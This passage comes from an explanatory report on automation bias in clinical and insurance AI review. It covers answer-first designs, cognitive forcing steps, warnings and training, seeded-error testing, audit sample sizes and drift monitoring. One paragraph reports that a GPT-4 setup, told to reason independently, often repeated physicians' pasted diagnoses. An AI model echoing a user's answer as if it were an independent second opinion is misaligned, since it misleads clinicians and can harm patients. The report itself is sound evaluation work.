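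*Who Goes First?* (2022) compared two ways of showing AI flags to 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings on animal X-rays. Eleven saw the flags from the start. The other eight gave their own answers first and could revise them after seeing the flags. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second group 65% (p = 0.07). When the AI did not flag a finding, the groups reported it about equally often (7% and 8%), so the experiment provides little evidence that answering first prevents misses.

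Answering first made people less likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. On findings that radiologists usually agree about, those who answered first were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the other group. When the AI was right, they were right 94% of the time, compared with 96% for the other group. Overall accuracy was almost the same (90% and 91%).

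The radiologists who answered first revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, and kept their own answer in about 95% of the cases where they and the AI disagreed. The AI was more accurate than they were, so they missed some correct answers by keeping their own. In the laboratory experiment on cancer cues described earlier, people who had to search first also made less use of correct cues.

A randomised trial with physicians found that neither using AI from the start nor answering first had a clear advantage over the other. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 American physicians up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 that they had set up to compare its reasoning with the physician's. One group of 27 could use the AI from the start, while the other 43 physicians answered with their usual resources, then saw the AI's opinion and could revise their answers.

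| | AI first | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |

The second group had scored 75% before seeing the AI, so both orders seem to have helped. After adjustment, the AI-first group scored 3.0 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 points lower to 7.6 points higher. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that would most affect a patient's care, the AI-first group scored a statistically significant 8.9 points higher.

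These results don't show which order is safer when the AI is wrong. The researchers planted no errors, and the AI alone scored at least as well as the physicians who used it, so a physician who relied heavily on it would have done well in this trial but badly in one with many wrong outputs.

The trial also exposed a problem specific to language models. Physicians who answered before consulting the AI pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. The model had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but it often repeated them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time in this group, compared with 3% when the AI produced its list without seeing a physician's answer. The physician may then mistake a repetition of their own answer for an independent second opinion. A hospital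 could prevent this by having the software produce the AI's answer from the case alone and reveal it after the physician has submitted their own.

The evidence on whether answering first takes longer is mixed. In the trial, the 57-second difference could be due to chance. But six physicians in the answer-first group had not followed the instructions. Without them, the group's average rose to 723 seconds, which was significantly longer, by 92 seconds, than the average with AI first. At that rate, 20 such cases a day would take an extra half-hour. The veterinary radiologists, by contrast, spent no longer when they answered first.

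Having reviewers answer before they see the AI's output makes most sense when they are good at the task on their own and would otherwise stop searching if the AI flagged nothing. It makes less sense when the AI is much more accurate than the reviewer, unless the reviewer also learns when to defer to it. Insurance reviewers could do the equivalent by reading the request before the AI's summary, but nobody appears to have tested this.

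### Steps that make people think first

Recording an answer first is a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they accept a suggestion. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three such steps on 199 members of the public, who looked at photographs of meals and chose which high-carbohydrate ingredient to replace. Some had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some had to click to see it. Other participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. The AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

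When the AI was wrong, people followed its suggestion 64% of the time if they saw it immediately, compared with 48% if they went through one of the extra steps. With the extra steps, the share who found the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%, but people without AI found it 49% of the time. The three steps did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a short delay.

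Overall performance did not improve. Across all the meals, 56% of people found the right ingredient with immediate suggestions and 57% with an extra step. Since the second group did better when the AI was wrong, the averages imply that they did slightly worse when it was right, at about 67% compared with 72%. In a clinic where most outputs are right, even a small loss on those outputs could outweigh the errors that the extra step prevents.

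People may also dislike the extra work. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) summarises the meal experiment as showing that users gave the lowest ratings to the steps that worked best. The original results are less clear. Participants rated the systems with extra steps as more complex, but the differences in trust and preference could be due to chance. The people who trusted the AI most also followed its wrong suggestions most often, so a hospital shouldn't choose between notices by asking reviewers which they prefer.

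### Selective doubt and general distrust

An intervention can reduce over-reliance just by making people ignore the AI more often. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) checked for this by counting how often people followed right and wrong advice. The researchers recruited 400 members of the public, who answered two questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT) and estimated the number of beans in two jars. Each person answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again.

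One group saw ordinary advice. A second also saw a sentence reminding them to verify the advice because the model might lack context. A third saw advice with highlights on words for which model uncertainty was high. A fourth saw the reasoning without the final answer and had to work out the answer themselves. The table covers LSAT questions on which the person's first answer differed from the advice.

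| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% | 1.2 |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 1.6 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.4 |
| Final answer hidden | 58% | 37% | 1.5 |

The ratio is the share of right advice that people followed divided by the share of wrong advice they followed. A ratio of 1 means they were no better than chance at telling right advice from wrong. Only the reminder raised the ratio significantly. Highlighting and hiding the answer both clearly reduced reliance on wrong advice. People also seemed to follow less of the right advice, though that drop could be due to chance. None of the three changes significantly improved final accuracy.

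The reminder did not significantly improve the ratio for the jars. Hiding the answer cut the share of people who moved towards good advice about the jars from 91% to 67%. Participants saw the reminder on only four questions, and the researchers warn that people might learn to ignore it over time. That is likely for a doctor who sees the same sentence for every patient.

Studies of clinicians give less reason to rely on general warnings. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (2023), Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues showed some radiologists a video about the limits of medical AI, some a video about its strengths, and some both. The videos had little effect, and radiologists still followed both right and wrong suggestions. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes a chest X-ray experiment in which clinicians followed wrong advice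 even after being told the system was unreliable.

Warnings about particular outputs look more promising, since physicians in the second Pakistani trial scored higher when they saw a rating for each recommendation. But the score combined three cases with correct advice and three with wrong advice, so it doesn't show whether physicians rejected more wrong advice, made better use of correct advice, or both.

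### Training and feedback

Training can improve reviewers' understanding of a tool but may not change what they do. Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust*, tested two tutorials on 20 Dutch radiologists who used AI to look for lung nodules. Both tutorials used three CT scans to show obvious cancers, false alarms and missed nodules. One also included four questions about what the AI could and couldn't do, with feedback on the answers.

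Both tutorials significantly improved the radiologists' understanding of the AI, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how many assessments they changed after seeing its output. Every radiologist had a tutorial, so the study can't show whether a tutorial changes decisions. With only ten people in each group, it could also have missed a modest benefit from the questions.

The first Pakistani trial has a similar gap, because all of its physicians had taken the training course. Strong and colleagues found that studies with targeted training tended to report better performance and more appropriate reliance, particularly among novices. That is a reason to offer training, but comparing different studies can't show that the training caused the improvement.

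The evidence for feedback is stronger, but it comes only from Li and Steyvers' laboratory task with coloured dots, in which people learned to correct for the AI's misleading confidence. Clinical reviewers rarely get such prompt feedback, but a training session with past cases could provide it because the hospital already knows which patients had cancer.

*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* proposes training that includes an independent first assessment, simulated cases with wrong AI advice, and a pause when the advice conflicts with the patient's condition. The paper doesn't report trial results for this training. It seems worth trying because it lets reviewers practise catching errors, which a lecture on automation bias doesn't.

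In RSNA's report on his mammography experiment, Dratsch suggests making reviewers feel accountable for their own decisions. But a hospital that holds them accountable only when they overrule the AI could make over-reliance worse, as keeping the AI's result on file may have done in the chest X-ray experiment.

### Testing a notice with seeded errors

A seeded error is a case with a known wrong AI output, placed in a reviewer's work to see whether the reviewer catches it. To test a notice, a hospital needs seeded false alarms, seeded misses and plenty of correct outputs, and it should score each kind separately. Kim and colleagues seeded only false alarms in their aneurysm study, so they didn't test how readers respond to misses.

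Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues' mammogram test is a better model. Radiologists gave each breast a BI-RADS category, and the AI's suggestion was wrong for eight of 30 breasts, too high for four and too low for four. Six of the wrong suggestions were off by one category, and the other two were off by two categories. The researchers limited the number and size of the errors so that radiologists would not lose trust in the AI altogether.

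Suppose a hospital tests two new notices against a weak one. Each group of reviewers sees 20 false alarms, 20 misses, 20 correct flags and 20 correct clean outputs. These are the invented average results:

| | Weak notice | Notice A | Notice B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms rejected, out of 20 | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| Misses caught, out of 20 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Correct flags accepted, out of 20 | 18 | 18 | 14 |
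| Correct clean outputs accepted, out of 20 | 18 | 18 | 14 |
| Correct decisions, out of 80 | 52 | 60 | 52 |

A and B would score the same on a test that contained only seeded errors. Including correct outputs shows that A made reviewers better at spotting errors, while B made them distrust the outputs in general.

Notice B would be worse than the weak notice in practice, because ordinary screening contains far more correct outputs than this test. If reviewers behaved the same way when using the invented mammography tool to screen 10,000 women, they would catch two more of the ten cancers the tool missed. But they would also dismiss 18 more of the 90 it flagged and recall nearly 1,600 more healthy women.

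The test also needs a group of reviewers who work without AI. If they catch only six of the 20 seeded misses, then catching six with the weak notice is not evidence of over-reliance. A hospital could also show the same mammogram with a correct flag to some reviewers and with a false clean output to others. Any difference between the two groups would then come from the output, not the difficulty of the image.

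Real errors from the tool's past use make better test cases than invented ones, which may be unusually easy or hard to spot. For coverage decisions, an insurer could use old requests for which independent clinicians have since agreed on the correct outcome. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* argues that language models can now write realistic cases cheaply enough for hospitals to test clinicians and AI together before using the AI on patients. Written cases work for testing coverage review and diagnostic advice, but testing image reading requires images.

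Reviewers in a test session know that someone is watching, and Evans and colleagues found that radiologists missed more cancers in daily work than in the laboratory. Seeding errors into daily work would therefore be a more realistic test, but it carries risks and takes time away from real cases. Reviewers should know that the programme exists, though not which cases are seeded, and the software must stop every decision on a seeded case before it reaches a patient's record or triggers a payment.

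The results are better for judging a notice than for grading individual reviewers. Someone who catches ten of 20 seeded misses could have a true catch rate from about 27% to 73%. Pooling many reviewers gives a more precise average, but the hospital also needs enough different cases. Results from 100 people reading the same four images would mostly reflect how hard those images are.

### How many clean outputs to check

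The false omission rate (FOR) in a notice has to come from an audit, and a small audit with no misses proves very little. The chance of finding no misses is:

chance of no misses = (1 − FOR)ⁿ

If a hospital checks 300 randomly chosen clean outputs and finds no misses, it can be fairly confident that the false omission rate (FOR) is below 1%. With an FOR of 1%, the chance of finding no misses in 300 is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. When a check finds no misses, a quick way to estimate this upper limit is to divide three by the number of outputs checked.

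In a programme where 1% of women have cancer, that result is almost useless, because a tool that never flagged anybody would have an FOR of 1%. To show that the FOR is below the invented tool's 0.11%, the hospital would have to check about 2,700 clean outputs and find no misses. If it found one miss, it would have to check about 4,300 in total.

Even a good tool could easily fail this test. If its true FOR were exactly at the 0.11% limit, an audit of 2,700 would find about three misses on average, and none only 5% of the time. If the true FOR were 0.05%, less than half the limit, the audit would still find at least one miss about 75% of the time.

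A hospital can usually estimate missed cancers more efficiently by starting with patients who turned out to have cancer and looking up what the AI had reported than by rereading thousands of normal mammograms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 women are diagnosed within two years, and the tool had missed ten of them. The hospital can then estimate that the tool misses between about 5% and 18% of cancers, which corresponds to a false omission rate (FOR) of between 0.05% and 0.2%. However, the hospital has to wait two years and find out about cancers diagnosed elsewhere.

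Measuring false alarms takes far fewer cases. If 92 of 100 randomly chosen flags are wrong, the true false discovery rate (FDR) is probably between 85% and 96%. Coverage decisions are also easier to audit, because errors are more common. If 5% of automatic approvals are wrong, a random sample of 300 would contain about 15 errors, enough to estimate that the true rate is between roughly 3% and 8%.

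A reviewer's own records can help with the part of the notice about which cases the tool misses. Pesapane recommends that radiologists write one line whenever they overrule the AI or it changes their minds, and look for patterns after a year. This log can't replace an audit, because it leaves out every cancer that both the radiologist and the AI missed.

### When the model or the patients change

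A notice can become wrong as soon as the tool or the way it is used changes. The figures in the mammogram notice would no longer hold in a clinic where cancer was more common, even if the tool worked equally well there. An insurer that changed its physiotherapy requirement from six weeks to 12 would need new figures even if the software stayed the same. New scanners, software updates and changes to the threshold are also reasons to recalculate.

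The quickest check is to count flags. The invented tool flags an average of 108 in every 1,000 women, and if nothing had changed, the count would usually fall between about 89 and 127. If it flagged 150 of the next 1,000, something would almost certainly have changed. The London screening services noticed a surge like this within about two weeks.

Counting flags would not reveal a sharp rise in misses, however. If an update made the tool miss five of every ten cancers instead of one, it would flag 104 women per 1,000 instead of 108, well within the normal range. To catch this, the hospital could keep a fixed set of past mammograms from women with cancer and run each new version on it before switching over. If the old version flagged 90 of 100 and the new one only 75, the hospital would know that the new version missed more cancers before it affected any patient. The set would need new cases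 whenever the hospital changed its scanners.

The hospital should also retest its reviewers, because a change in the tool's accuracy may not produce the same change in theirs. *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* tested a new version of a tool that screens for a bowel blockage in children. The AI alone had a sensitivity of 81.7%. Three radiologists had a sensitivity of 49.7% without it and 47.6% with it, although their specificity rose from 77.1% to 93%. A hospital relying on a notice based only on the tool's own results would have expected the radiologists to miss far fewer cases than they did.

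The old figures should be removed from the screen until the new ones are ready. A temporary notice could read: "The software changed on 3 March. We do not yet know how often the new version is wrong. Do not use the old figures."
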